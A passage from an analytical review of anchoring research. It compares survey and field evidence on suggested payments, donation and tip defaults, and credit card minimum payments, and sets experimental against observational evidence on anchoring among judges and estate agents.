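| Media bundle, default $14 or $28.88 | $10.68 and $11.26 (not significant) | $13.01 and $15.78 |
| Doughnut, $1 or $3 | $0.91 and $0.84 (not significant) | $0.82 and $1.49 |

Surveys did not exaggerate every effect. The $0.25 and $1.75 signs produced a difference of 70 cents in the survey and 60 cents in the field. The $3 and $9 defaults had a larger effect in the field, at $1.20 against $0.89 in the survey (d is about 0.5 in the field, calculated from the test statistic, and 0.28 in the survey). But all four cases showed an effect in the survey, and only two did in the field. A shop that relied on the survey could have roughly predicted the size of the effects that did occur, but would not have known which suggestions would fail.

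The table's labels make the contrast between the field and survey results for the $14 and $28.88 defaults look more certain than it is. The field difference was 58 cents (95% interval about −2 cents to $1.18), and the survey difference was $2.77 (interval about $0.74 to $4.80). These intervals overlap, although the survey effect became clearer when the researchers capped the highest answers. The results clearly disagree for the $1 and $3 doughnut signs, where the field interval is about −24 to +10 cents and the survey interval is about 35 to 99 cents.

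The doughnut averages also suggest a reason for the disagreement. With no amount on the sign, people paid an average of $0.72 at the stand, but survey participants said they would pay $1.30. A suggestion of $1 was therefore above the usual payment in the field, where it raised the average, and below it in the survey, where it lowered the average. Hypothetical payments also extend higher than real ones, so an amount that almost nobody would really pay can look reasonable in a survey. Some of the difference between the survey and the field may come from a wider percentile gap between the same two numbers.

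This can't explain everything, because survey participants also responded to absurd amounts. They said they would pay $1.09 for a doughnut when the sign mentioned $1.75, and $1.52 when it mentioned $50.

Jung and her colleagues suspect that real payments are less sensitive to anchors than imagined ones. That may be right, but the field studies and surveys differed in other ways too. Only about one passer-by in a hundred bought a doughnut in the study with the $1 and $3 signs, so the field results describe people who wanted a doughnut at that moment. The survey participants hadn't chosen to buy anything, and they knew they were in a study. In List's terms, the population, the environment and awareness all changed along with the money. The earlier test with offers drawn from a box doesn't solve this, because everybody who drew an offer had already come up to the stand.

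A researcher could separate these causes by selling real doughnuts to survey participants, or by asking customers at the stand what they would pay and then giving them the doughnut free. Jung and her colleagues did neither. They point to the very large effect on the split between shop and authors, a field result in which the choice cost customers nothing. This fits their view, but dividing a fixed payment is a different task from deciding how much to spend. Incentives also made little or no difference in the large anchoring experiment that assigned them at random, which is a reason to doubt that money alone removed the effect.

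### Suggested donations

Charities face the same decision as the museums. *Defaults and Donations* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger field experiment on betterplace.org, a German donation website, covering 683,910 visits to donation pages and 22,792 donations. The donation form's default amount was zero, €10, €20 or €50. The three positive amounts were at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of earlier donations.

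When the default on the donation form was €20, between 21% and 24% of donors gave exactly that amount, compared with 12% to 13% when the form started at zero. Every positive default was the most common donation in its condition. However, the average amount per visitor did not differ significantly between conditions. It was €1.69 when the form started at zero, and €1.70, €1.68 and €1.77 with defaults of €10, €20 and €50.

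The totals stayed the same because the default moved people in both directions. Some people who would have given €5 or €10 gave the default €20 instead, as did others who would have given €25 or €50. The €50 default led more donors to give more than to give less, but fewer people donated. The share of visitors who gave fell from 3.35% to 3.23%, a loss of about 200 donations that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Dividing the averages by these shares shows that donors gave about €55 each with the €50 default and about €50 with the €10 default. Measuring only donors' gifts would therefore have made the high default look more successful than it was.

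Altmann and colleagues argue that this is not anchoring. An anchor should pull judgements towards itself, so a €50 default should also produce more donations of €40 and €45. They found more donations at exactly the default amount but no increase at nearby amounts. People may have taken the default as a recommendation, or paid little attention to it. The distinction also matters for the museums and online shops, because accepting a suggested amount is easier than using it as a starting point for one's own judgement.

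In the same experiment, a default also raised the total. After choosing a donation, people could add a percentage to support the website itself, and the form suggested 5%, 10% or 15% by default. The additions came to 2.94%, 3.88% and 4.78% of donations, and the website received roughly 80% more money with the highest default than with the lowest. At most 6% of people in any condition added more than the suggested percentage, so there were few people whose additions the default could reduce. A percentile gap alone would not show this, because the total also depends on how many people would otherwise have given more than the suggestion and how many would have given less.

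In a Costa Rican national park, *Anonymity, Reciprocity, and Conformity* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2008) found that a reference amount of $10 increased the average gift among visitors who gave something. The study's effects had the expected direction but were smaller than laboratory evidence had suggested. A later park experiment, reported in *Don't Tell Me What to Do, Tell Me Who to Follow!* (Alpízar and Martinsson, 2010), found that visitors followed information about what others gave but partly rejected a suggested donation. *Anchoring in payment* found no effect of other customers' payments, so such information evidently doesn't always influence what people pay. People buying a bundle online can judge the product, while park visitors have little besides other people's behaviour to go on when deciding how much to give.

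### Suggested tips

Tips resemble the website's additional percentage, since people decide on them after the main purchase, but suggestions have had clearer effects on tips. *Default Tips* (Haggag and Paci, 2014) used records of more than 13 million New York taxi rides. It compared rides just above and just below a threshold at which the suggested tips changed, because such rides should otherwise be very similar. The suggestions had a large effect on tip size. But more passengers left no tip by credit card when the suggestions were higher, as with the €50 default on the donation website. Some of them may have tipped in cash.

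Passengers may accept a suggested tip without judging it to be right. Donkor (2023), in *The Economic Value of Norm Conformity and Menu Opt Out Costs*, fitted a model to tips from a sample of New York taxi rides. In the model, passengers care about what they spend, about departing from the customary tip and about the trouble of choosing an amount that isn't on the menu. He estimates that the last two both matter a lot to passengers, relative to the fare. A passenger might therefore press 20% to avoid embarrassment or extra effort, so the suggestion could change the payment without changing what the passenger thinks the driver deserves.

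Even when suggested amounts raise tips, they could hurt the business if customers resent them and stay away. Purdue University's *Feel manipulated when restaurants suggest tips* (2023) describes a study in which 134 people imagined ordering a pizza for about $29 through an app. Half saw suggested tips of 15%, 20% and 25%, with 20% already selected. They chose higher tips than people who saw an empty box, but they also felt manipulated.

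Alexander, Boone and Lynn (2021), in *The Effects of Tip Recommendations on Customer Tipping, Satisfaction, Repatronage, and Spending*, looked for such consequences among real customers of a laundry app by randomly assigning tip recommendations across 94,571 orders from 24,637 customers. The recommendations affected tips but not customers' reported satisfaction, how often they came back or how much they spent. These results apply to recommendations between $2 and $10, or between 5% and 25% of the bill. The effect on tips was in the same direction as in the pizza study. Participants in that study may well have felt manipulated, but the laundry customers either did not feel that way or felt it too weakly to change what they did next.

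## The minimum payment on a credit card bill

The minimum payment shown on a credit card bill may also influence how much people pay. It is the least a cardholder can pay in a month without risking a late fee. In Britain it is typically 1% of the balance plus interest and fees, or £5 if that is more. Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, calculate that someone paying only the minimum would take 18 years and 6 months to clear a debt of £1,000 at 18.9% interest, because the minimum falls from about £25 a month to £5 as the debt shrinks. Paying £25 every month would clear the debt in 5 years and 1 month and save over £750 in interest.

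If the minimum payment acts as an anchor, showing it on the bill should make people pay less. In *The Cost of Anchoring on Credit-Card Minimum Repayments*, Stewart (2009) gave 413 volunteers a mock bill for £435.76 and asked how much they would pay. The mean repayment was £99 (23% of the bill) when the bill included the minimum of £5.42, and £175 (40%) when it didn't.

Some cardholders also mistake the minimum for advice. The consumer organisation Which? surveyed British cardholders who made minimum payments, and 48% thought that their card provider recommended the amount. Half thought that most people paid it, although only about a quarter do. Hiding the minimum could therefore raise payments by preventing these misunderstandings, even if the number itself does not act as an anchor.

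### The regulator's experiments

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in Britain, was considering whether to make lenders hide the minimum. Its researchers first repeated Stewart's experiment online, as reported in *Increasing credit card payments using choice architecture* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2018). They showed 699 people a bill for £977.17. Participants chose to pay £447 on average when they saw the minimum of £23.97 and £535 when they didn't. The difference was about £88 (95% interval £26 to £150), which is 9% of the bill and roughly half the effect that Stewart found.

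*Weighing anchor on credit card debt* (Guttman-Kenney, Leary and Stewart, 2018) reports a larger experiment with 3,044 people who had recently opened a card with a large British lender. Each saw a bill for £532.60 or £3,217.36 on a screen that imitated a real payment page. Hiding the minimum cut the share who chose to pay exactly that amount from 28.5% to less than 2%. The average payment rose by 8.8 to 13.8 percentage points of the balance (95% interval), or about £60 on the small bill and £355 on the large one.

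The payments in this experiment were hypothetical, but the researchers checked how realistic the answers were against participants' real card records. Among people who saw the minimum, the correlation between what they said they would pay and what they had paid on a similar bill of their own was 0.37 for the small bill and 0.42 for the large one. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues took this and two similar comparisons as reassurance that hiding the minimum might have a similar effect on real payments.

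However, the check only covered people who saw the minimum both in the experiment and on their real bills. It shows that people who say they would pay a lot tend to do so. The regulator needed to know how much real payments would change if the minimum were removed, and this correlation doesn't measure that.

Adams and colleagues also expected the change to work in practice, because other research had suggested that most low repayments come from neglect rather than lack of money. The FCA tried to arrange a field trial, but no lender was willing and able to run one.

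### Automatic payments in Britain

Two lenders did agree to test a related change. People who open a credit card online can usually set up an automatic payment of the minimum, a fixed amount they choose, or the full balance. The lenders removed the minimum option for about half of the new customers who reached the page with these choices. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (*American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, 2025) followed 40,708 cards from the main lender.

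In the control group, 36.9% of customers set up automatic minimum payments, compared with only 9.6% of those who didn't see the option. Most of the others chose a fixed amount instead. The second lender saw an even larger shift towards fixed amounts and was so concerned that it stopped its trial after a week. At the main lender, the effect was still present after seven statements, or about six months. By then, 30.1% of the control group paid exactly the minimum, and the share was 7.1 percentage points lower in the other group (95% interval 6.2 to 7.9).

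But debt hardly changed. After seven statements, average debt in the control group was £1,963, and hiding the option raised it by £4 (95% interval from a £30 fall to a £38 rise). As a share of the statement balance, debt fell by 0.5 percentage points (interval from a 1.2-point fall to a 0.2-point rise).

The researchers calculate that the shift in enrolment alone should have reduced debt by about 4.5%, or roughly £88 per card, a far larger reduction than any in the interval. The calculation assumes that people who choose a fixed amount because they can't see the minimum option will end up with the same debt as people who choose a fixed amount anyway. That assumption was wrong, partly because many people in the first group chose very low amounts. The lender collects the fixed amount or the minimum, whichever is larger, so a customer who picks £25 pays only the minimum once it rises above £25.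 Balances grew in the first months after people opened their cards, and the minimums grew with them. By the seventh statement, hiding the option had raised enrolment in fixed payments by 16.7 percentage points, but enrolment in fixed payments above the minimum by only 8.6 (95% interval 7.7 to 9.4).

Other customers didn't set up an automatic payment at all, so total enrolment was 4.4 points lower after seven statements (interval 3.6 to 5.2). People without an automatic payment can forget to pay. Across all statements, the share of customers who missed a payment rose by 0.4 points (interval 0.2 to 0.6), although serious arrears did not increase.

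Customers also seem to have made smaller payments by hand. Over seven statements, automatic payments rose by £27 per card (interval £7 to £48), while manual payments fell by £19 (interval from a £46 fall to a £9 rise), though that fall could be due to chance. Total payments clearly didn't rise by much. They increased by about £7 (interval from a £25 fall to a £38 rise), compared with a control average of £1,277. However, payments as a share of spending on the card rose by 2.0 points (interval 1.0 to 3.0), so hiding the option may have helped slightly.

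The trial shows why it matters whether a study measures the immediate choice (the option a customer selects on the altered page) or the final outcome (the debt that the regulator wanted to reduce). Enrolment in minimum payments fell by nearly three quarters, so anyone who looked only at enrolment would have judged the change a success. Stewart's experiment and the FCA's online studies measured only a hypothetical immediate choice. Even if their results had perfectly predicted real payments on the next bill, they could not have shown what people would owe six months later.

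### Manual payments in an American app

The British trial also differs from Stewart's experiment in the decision people faced. Stewart's volunteers were deciding how much to pay on a bill that either showed a minimum payment of £5.42 or didn't. The British customers had just opened their cards and were choosing a rule for paying future bills, and the trial removed the option to pay whatever the minimum turned out to be. It is therefore weak evidence on whether a specific minimum anchors the payments people make by hand.

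In *Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments*, Guttman-Kenney (2025) used a design much closer to Stewart's and asked directly whether the online results carry over to real payments. He studied 6,714 customers of an American lender who used its app to choose how much to pay. The 4,542 in the control group could select the current balance, the statement balance, half the statement balance or the minimum, or type in an amount. Another 1,096 saw the same screen without the minimum, and 1,076 saw neither the minimum nor the half-balance option. As in the larger FCA experiment, anyone who entered less than the minimum got a warning stating the minimum.

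Payments did not increase. After three statements, when Guttman-Kenney had planned to evaluate the trial, the control group had paid 32.9% of the balance on average. Hiding only the minimum changed this share by 0.2 percentage points, and hiding both options by 0.9 points (95% interval −1.4 to 3.2). After six statements, the estimates were −1.3 and −0.5 points, and neither was statistically significant. The lender's customers didn't reduce their debt either.

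The table compares the online experiments with the two field trials. Here and below, the intervals for the American trial are calculated from its standard errors.

| Study | Payment | Change in share paying exactly the minimum | Change in average payment, as % of balance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, online | Imagined | −11 points (minimum or less) | +9.0 (2.7 to 15.3) |
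| Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, online | Imagined | −27 points | +11.3 (8.8 to 13.8) |
| Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, British trial | Real, mostly automatic enrolment | −7 points | +0.6 (−0.02 to 1.2) |
| Guttman-Kenney, American trial, minimum hidden | Real, mostly manual | −4 points | +0.2 (−2.2 to 2.6) |

The larger online experiment predicted that almost nobody would pay exactly the minimum once it was hidden. In the American app, the share paying exactly the minimum fell only from 16.2% to about 12%. Some customers paid up to a dollar more than the minimum instead, and more of them chose small round amounts.

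The app's records show that many customers who couldn't see the minimum learned it from a warning. In the control group, the first amount that customers tried was below the minimum about 34% of the time (counting those who tried to continue without choosing an amount). This rose to about 53% when the minimum was hidden and 64% when both options were hidden. The app then warned them and showed the minimum, and most raised their payment to that amount or slightly more. In the larger FCA experiment, by contrast, only 4.7% of people who couldn't see the minimum first entered less than it. Unlike people with an imaginary bill, real customers faced a late fee if they paid too little, so they had a reason to find out the minimum.

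The American trial therefore hid the minimum less completely than Stewart did. Customers had held their cards for nearly nine months on average, and the app had shown them the minimum before the trial began. The trial is a good test of what would happen if a regulator made lenders remove the minimum from the payment screen, but a weaker test of what people would pay if they didn't know it. But a regulator could hardly keep the amount secret while lenders still charge people for paying less.

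### Anchor or target

Guttman-Kenney argues that the minimum is a target rather than an anchor, and that it raises payments because people who would otherwise pay less make an effort to reach it. He points out that customers' first choices were lower when the minimum was hidden. If the minimum had been an anchor holding payments down, hiding it should have raised those choices. With both options hidden, the first choice fell by 4.3 percentage points of the balance (95% interval 2.7 to 5.9).

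But he also describes customers entering low amounts to reveal the minimum, and these entries don't show what they wanted to pay. Without the blank and zero entries, the fall was 1.8 points (interval 0.2 to 3.4), and hiding only the minimum made almost no difference. Even these figures may include people who typed $1 to trigger the warning.

His other test uses the payments closest to the minimum. If the minimum were an anchor, about half of these payments should be below it. He estimates that about 98% are at or above it. However, the late fee would produce this pattern by itself, because paying a dollar less than the minimum saves a dollar but risks a fee. The minimum could still lower the payments of people who would otherwise pay much more.

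There is some evidence that the minimum payment acts as an anchor. Keys and Wang (2019) in the United States and Medina and Negrin (2022) in Mexico studied what happened when minimum payments changed. Some people paid more in ways that lack of money alone could not explain, which both pairs of researchers attributed to anchoring. Neither pair found a significant change in debt. The results could also be explained by customers using the minimum as a target and aiming to pay slightly more than it.

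The randomised comparison is more informative. About 18% of the American customers had usually paid above the minimum, but by no more than $50. An anchor should affect this group most, because they could evidently afford more than the minimum but paid close to it. Hiding both options changed their payments by −0.6 points (interval −3.6 to 2.5).

The half-balance option had a similar effect to the default donations on the German website. Showing it led about 3.6% more customers to pay exactly half, but it did not raise the average payment. Some of these customers would otherwise have paid a little less than half, and others would have paid in full.

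### Whether cardholders had the money

People given an imaginary bill can say they would pay £100 even if they don't have it. Both field studies suggest that many real cardholders could not easily have paid more. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues also had bank records for 3,753 people in the British trial, from before they opened the card. Their median bank balance at a single point in time was £370. Over 90 days, the median cardholder's lowest balance was £5, and 84% had a lowest balance of £500 or less.

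The larger FCA experiment gives this explanation some support. Participants who reported serious financial difficulty stopped choosing the exact minimum when it was hidden, but their average payment did not rise significantly. The American customers may have been in a similar position, since their typical credit scores were near 560 and their average credit limits were about $290.

Still, lack of cash probably isn't the whole explanation. The lowest balance in 90 days is a strict measure, since someone with $5 the day before payday may have $1,500 the day after. On the day before the American trial began, 1,988 customers had at least $1,001 in the bank, and the average card balance in the trial was only about $208. Hiding the minimum changed these customers' payments by 0.3 points (interval −2.8 to 3.3), far below the online effect. Some of the money in their accounts was no doubt for rent,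 but many of them could presumably have paid another $20.

Only 292 customers had kept at least $1,001 in spare cash throughout the previous 90 days. For them, the estimated effect of hiding both options on payments was 5.9 points, with an interval from −3 to 15. That interval includes zero and the entire interval from the larger online experiment, so the trial can't show whether people who always have spare cash respond as the survey participants did.

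It is also hard to say how much of the gap comes from differences between the people studied and how much from the use of real bills. The larger FCA experiment and the British trial both recruited people who had opened cards with large British lenders in early 2017, but gave them different decisions. The American customers faced almost the same decision as the FCA's participants, but had much smaller bills and probably less money. Showing the American lender's customers an imaginary bill on the same screens would help separate the two explanations.

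The FCA later announced that it would consult on making lenders hide the minimum, then put the plan on hold, partly because of the pandemic. Requiring people to pay more has had clearer effects in Quebec. Research cited by Guttman-Kenney found that raising the minimum there to 5% of the balance persistently reduced credit card debt, but also reduced access to credit cards.

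## Judges, house valuers and the numbers put before them

Judges and house valuers estimate or set figures for a living, but in experiments they are not much better at ignoring an arbitrary number than people without special training, such as most cardholders and museum visitors. Their behaviour in real courts and house sales is harder to determine, because the numbers they see there are rarely arbitrary.

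Judges can reach very different decisions on the same case, which leaves plenty of room for an anchor to influence the sentence. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, reviewed experiments in which experienced judges read the same file and the same passages of the penal code. Their decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison in a shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years in a rape case.

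### The dice experiment

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested whether a random number would affect sentencing. In one experiment, 39 judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the file of a fictional woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, which the instructions described as random. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, then passed sentence as the judge. According to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, the average sentences were about four months after the low demand and six after the high one.

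Some participants may not have believed that the number was random, so in the next experiment 52 junior lawyers rolled dice themselves and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give either three or nine. 79% of the lawyers said the number was not relevant to their decision, but those who rolled nine still gave longer sentences than those who rolled three (d = 0.80).

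According to Englich's own review, the participants in the dice experiment were junior lawyers, and the experienced judges and prosecutors took part in the experiment with the printed number. Yet people often cite the dice experiment as evidence about experienced judges, and Bennett (2014), in *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing*, quotes the original article as saying that it was.

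Both samples were small. The 95% interval for the dice effect runs from about d = 0.2 to d = 1.4, and the interval for the judges and prosecutors only just excludes zero. The chapter *Anchoring effect* describes an earlier experiment in which trial judges with more than 15 years' experience gave sentences almost eight months longer when a non-expert had demanded 34 months instead of 12. Only 16 such judges took part, and the interval for that result includes zero. Together, the experiments are good evidence that an irrelevant number can shift a professional's sentence, but they give only a rough estimate of the size of the shift.

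The experiments also required participants to evaluate the number before passing sentence, whereas a real judge doesn't have to evaluate a number shouted from the public gallery. Englich also tested shouts from a spectator, who called out either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) points out that her anchoring effect could disappear when participants didn't have to evaluate the demand. If that holds generally, the experiments overstate the influence of numbers that a judge merely overhears.

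### Whether expertise protects

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 93 effect sizes from 29 studies. The 8,549 participants included 2,177 people classed as legal professionals, 244 of whom were law students. All the participants decided cases that researchers had written or recorded for the studies.

The table gives the average effects as d, with 95% intervals where they are most useful. The first column compares people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and the second compares people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one.

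| | Anchor or no anchor | High or low anchor |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 (0.44 to 0.73) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) |
| Corrected for publication bias | 0.40 (0.29 to 0.52) | 0.62 (0.40 to 0.84) |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant anchor | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Anchor from one of the parties | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant anchor | 0.59 | 0.65 (two effects only) |

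The correction for publication bias uses trim-and-fill, which assumes that the results of small studies scatter evenly around the true effect. If the weak results are missing, the method adds mirror images of the strong ones and recalculates the average. Here it added 14 effects to each column and lowered both averages by about a third. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such methods perform poorly when the true effect varies between studies, as it clearly does here. The corrected figures are therefore approximate.

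Professionals showed slightly less anchoring than laypeople in both columns, but neither difference was significant. The comparison is also indirect, because few studies gave the same case to both groups. These figures are compatible with expertise having a small protective effect or none, but they rule out the idea that legal training makes people immune to anchoring.

The average anchoring effect for professionals hides large differences between tasks. The meta-analysis includes three comparisons of high and low anchors among international arbitrators, with about 100 participants each. The effects were d = 1.75, 0.36 and 0.03. The average would therefore be a poor guide to how much a particular number will influence an arbitrator.

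The judges who gave anything from acquittal to 15 months for one shoplifter evidently did not share a narrow range of reasonable sentences. Expertise should narrow that range, because a judge knows what other courts have done in similar cases and can weigh those sentences against an anchor. But if anchoring grows with uncertainty, as the research on valuations suggests, these judges were still uncertain enough for an anchor to affect them.

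Judges may also struggle to acquire the kind of expertise that would help, because nobody tells them afterwards what the right sentence was. In Englich's studies, experienced judges felt much more certain of their sentences than junior lawyers did, but the prosecutor's demand influenced both groups equally.

A better test would train people chosen at random to be experts, which removes the other differences between judges and students. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* takes this approach by training some participants before a perceptual estimation task. According to its subtitle, expertise reduces susceptibility to anchoring effects. However, the benefit of training may not carry over to courts, because a criminal sentence, unlike a perceptual estimate, has no correct answer.

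Larger samples of judges have responded to subtler numbers. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) gave hypothetical cases to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. The judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to answer in months rather than years, and awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on damages, although a cap can only require them to award less. In the meta-analysis, the effect of the cap is d = 0.46 for 112 Canadian judges and 0.95 for 58 American judges.

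### Two demands in one case

A German judge normally hears two sentencing demands, one from the prosecution and one from the defence, rather than a single meaningless number like the one each lawyer got in the dice experiment. Imhoff and Nickolaus studied this situation in a preregistered experiment with 475 law students, many more than in the earlier experiments. The students read a manslaughter file containing police, medical and witness reports and both closing speeches. In the case, a man had found his partner kissing another man in a bar and hit him on the head with a bottle. The students then passed sentence without first having to judge either demand.

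The prosecution's and the defence's demands both affected the sentence. When the defence asked for 75 months, raising the prosecution's demand from 105 to 153 months lengthened the average sentence from 89 months to 103. With the prosecution's demand still at 153 months, lowering the defence's to 27 reduced the average to 85. These figures are for students who read the prosecution's speech first, but the results were almost the same when the defence's came first.

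Englich had suggested that defendants might benefit if the defence spoke first, because the prosecutor's number would otherwise come first and shift everyone's judgement towards it. Imhoff and Nickolaus found no sign of such an advantage. The students in their study could reread either speech, which may have weakened any effect of order, but real judges can also consult their notes.

The next table puts these results and two earlier ones on a common scale, the number of months added to the sentence for each extra month demanded. This is the difference in sentences divided by the difference in demands.

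| Participants | Source of the demand | Demands compared (months) | Months added per month demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and prosecutors | Random number | 3 and 9 | about 0.3 |
| Trial judges | Non-expert | 12 and 34 | about 0.35 |
| Law students | Prosecution | 105 and 153 | 0.29 |
| Law students | Defence | 27 and 75 | 0.37 |

The last two figures come from a statistical model and have 95% intervals of about ±0.12. The first two are much less certain. Still, a random number had roughly as much influence per month as a real prosecutor's demand, which is surprising if judges treat demands as information.

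Part of the explanation may be that the first two groups had to evaluate the number and the students didn't. The cases were also very different. *When Relevance Matters* (Gloeckner and Englich, 2015) is a fairer test because it compared relevant and irrelevant anchors within the same sentencing studies. Relevant anchors had more influence than irrelevant ones when the anchors were high, but not when they were low. For the second study, the meta-analysis puts the difference between high and low anchors at d = 1.49 when they were relevant and 0.74 when they were not. Irrelevant anchors still had an effect, but relevance appears to have increased it.

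The results from the manslaughter case are hard to classify. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that a judge may reasonably treat both lawyers as experts and give weight to what they ask for. A judge may also see the prosecution's demand as an upper limit. If a judge follows the demands for these reasons, the anchor is relevant context.

The spread of the sentences is more troubling than their average. The two demands averaged 90 months whether they were 30 or 126 months apart, and the average sentence hardly differed. But when the prosecution spoke first, the standard deviation of the sentences rose from 14 months with the closer demands to 31 with the more extreme ones. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed one side and some the other. If judges did the same, extreme demands would make a defendant's sentence depend more on which judge heard the case, even if the average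 sentence did not change.

### What court records can show

Court records show higher awards where plaintiffs claimed more, as we would expect if judges responded to demands in real cases as they do in experiments. Bystranowski and colleagues list several observational studies as support for anchoring in real rulings, including *Anchoring effect in real litigation* by Chang, Chen and Lin (2016). Englich cites similar patterns in criminal files, where sentences followed the prosecution's requests, and in bail decisions.

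But this pattern would appear even if no judge ever anchored. Suppose that lawyers always claim twice what their client has lost, and that judges ignore the claim and award exactly the loss. Someone who lost £10,000 claims £20,000 and receives £10,000, and someone who lost £100,000 claims £200,000 and receives £100,000. In the records, awards rise by exactly 50p for every extra pound claimed, even though the claims have no effect on the awards.

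More generally, suppose that

award = β × claim + γ × severity + other influences

where β is the effect of the claim itself and γ is the effect of the injury's severity. If a researcher has no measure of severity and the other influences are unrelated to the claim, the slope in the records is β + γδ, where δ is the amount by which severity rises with each extra pound claimed. In the example, β is 0, γ is 1 and δ is 0.5. Only β is anchoring.

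Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing cases with the same type of injury and the same medical bills, but this controls only for the severity they can measure. The lawyer and the judge have read the whole file and seen the plaintiff, so they know things that a database of judgments leaves out. If a client has an unusually painful version of a common injury, the lawyer will claim more and the judge will award more, so the comparison still overstates the claim's effect on the award.

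A further difficulty is that lawyers forecast what courts will award and set their claims accordingly, so expected awards may partly determine claims. Another is that many disputes settle before judgment. If an extravagant claim makes settlement less likely, the judgments in the records come from an unusual set of cases.

An experiment avoids these problems by changing the claim while keeping the injury the same. In Chapman and Bornstein's experiment, as described in the meta-analysis, a larger claim raised the damages without making the harm seem more severe. This is evidence against the idea that people award more only because they infer a worse injury from a larger claim. But the three comparisons that the meta-analysis took from this study had at most 14 participants each, all of them students. The study can't show how much of the slope in real judgments is due to anchoring.

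The same difficulty affects the argument of Bennett, who has sentenced more than 4,000 people as a US federal judge. Federal judges must calculate a recommended range for each sentence from official guidelines, and Bennett thinks that this range anchors them because they see it early. The guidelines were binding until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Many judges had complained that the guidelines were too harsh, but sentences mostly stayed about as long as before. In the 2011 fiscal year, judges went above the range for only 1.9% of defendants, and went below it without the government's support for 18.6%.

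Anchoring could produce this pattern, but judges could also stay close to the range to treat similar offenders alike or to reduce appeals. Judges must by law consider the guidelines, so the range is relevant to their decisions. Sentences may also have changed little because many judges disliked the guidelines less than the most vocal judges did.

Bennett's proposed remedy would make a good field experiment. He wants probation officers to put the offender's history and circumstances first in their report, so that the judge can write down a provisional range before seeing the official one. If courts introduced this order for randomly chosen real cases, the guidelines and the mix of offenders would be the same in both groups, and comparing the sentences would show how much seeing the official range early affects them.

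Without randomisation, researchers can look for a point where a number changes abruptly and little else does. Campbell (2023) compared offenders sentenced just before and just after a birthday. Someone who is 19 years and 364 days old is practically the same as someone two days older, but their ages start with different digits. The probability of incarceration jumped at the 20th birthday. The scores that courts use to summarise an offender's previous convictions also rose at that age and accounted for part of the jump, but some of it remained after Campbell adjusted for them.

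This is left-digit bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the first digit of a number, rather than anchoring. But it is better evidence about irrelevant numerical cues in real sentencing than a correlation between demands and sentences, because the severity of offences shouldn't jump overnight. Campbell found no jump at the 19th, 21st, 22nd or 30th birthdays, though a general left-digit bias should also appear at 30. Perhaps judges are more lenient towards teenagers as a group, or the one jump found among the five birthdays tested was a fluke.

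### List prices and house sales

Northcraft and Neale (1987) gave estate agents different list prices for the same house and asked them to value it. The list price influenced their valuations, even though estate agents usually learn what a house sold for and so seem better placed than judges to resist an anchor. Englich counts this among the studies in which professional experience did not reduce the bias.

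The experiment used only one house, so differences in quality cannot explain why agents valued it more highly when the list price was higher. But a list price is relevant to a house's value, so the agents were not necessarily wrong to move their valuations towards it.

An experiment like this is easier to compare with sales records if both are expressed as the percentage change in valuation for each 10% change in list price. Suppose that agents value a house at £210,000 when its list price is £200,000, and at £222,000 when its list price is £240,000. The 20% rise in list price raises the valuation by 5.7%, or a little under 3% for each 10%. This assumes that the effect is proportional, and the figure may not hold for a house listed at three times its value. On the same scale, raising the prosecution's demand in the manslaughter experiment from 105 to 153 months added about 3% to the sentence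 for each extra 10% demanded.

Sales records would probably give a much higher figure for reasons that have nothing to do with anchoring. Suppose two houses have the same floor area and number of bedrooms, but one has a new kitchen that makes it worth 10% more. Its owner asks 10% more and gets it. If the database doesn't record kitchens, it will show a 10% higher list price leading to a 10% higher sale price, even if every buyer judged both houses perfectly. The new kitchen has the same effect here as the severity of the injury in the court records.

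A researcher might try to remove this problem by estimating what each house should have cost and treating only the part of the list price above that estimate as the anchor. This works to the extent that the estimate includes everything buyers can see. Otherwise, some of the apparent overpricing is quality that the researcher didn't measure. More sales records do not help, because they would all omit the same things.

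Even randomly assigned list prices in real sales would not measure the same thing as the experiment with agents. A high list price can discourage viewings, and it changes where the bargaining starts. Some overpriced houses never sell and so are missing from the records, much as the expensive doughnut sign drove away customers who would have paid little. An agent's valuation involves none of this. The list price could therefore have a large effect on agents' valuations and a small or even negative effect on what the seller finally receives.

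The difference between an agent's valuation and a sale price is therefore partly due to method. Unmeasured quality, the absence of unsold houses from the sales data and bargaining would separate the two figures even if agents and buyers anchored equally. Anchoring might also be weaker in sales, where buyers risk their own money, compare other houses and have weeks to think. To measure that reduction, researchers would have to vary the list price at random for real buyers and record both what those buyers thought the house was worth and what they paid. Court records have a similar limitation. Their slope, however steep or shallow, does not prove that judges anchor more than the experiments suggest, or that statutes and the presence of a real defendant stop them from anchoring.

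## Bonuses, penalties and the wording of gains and losses

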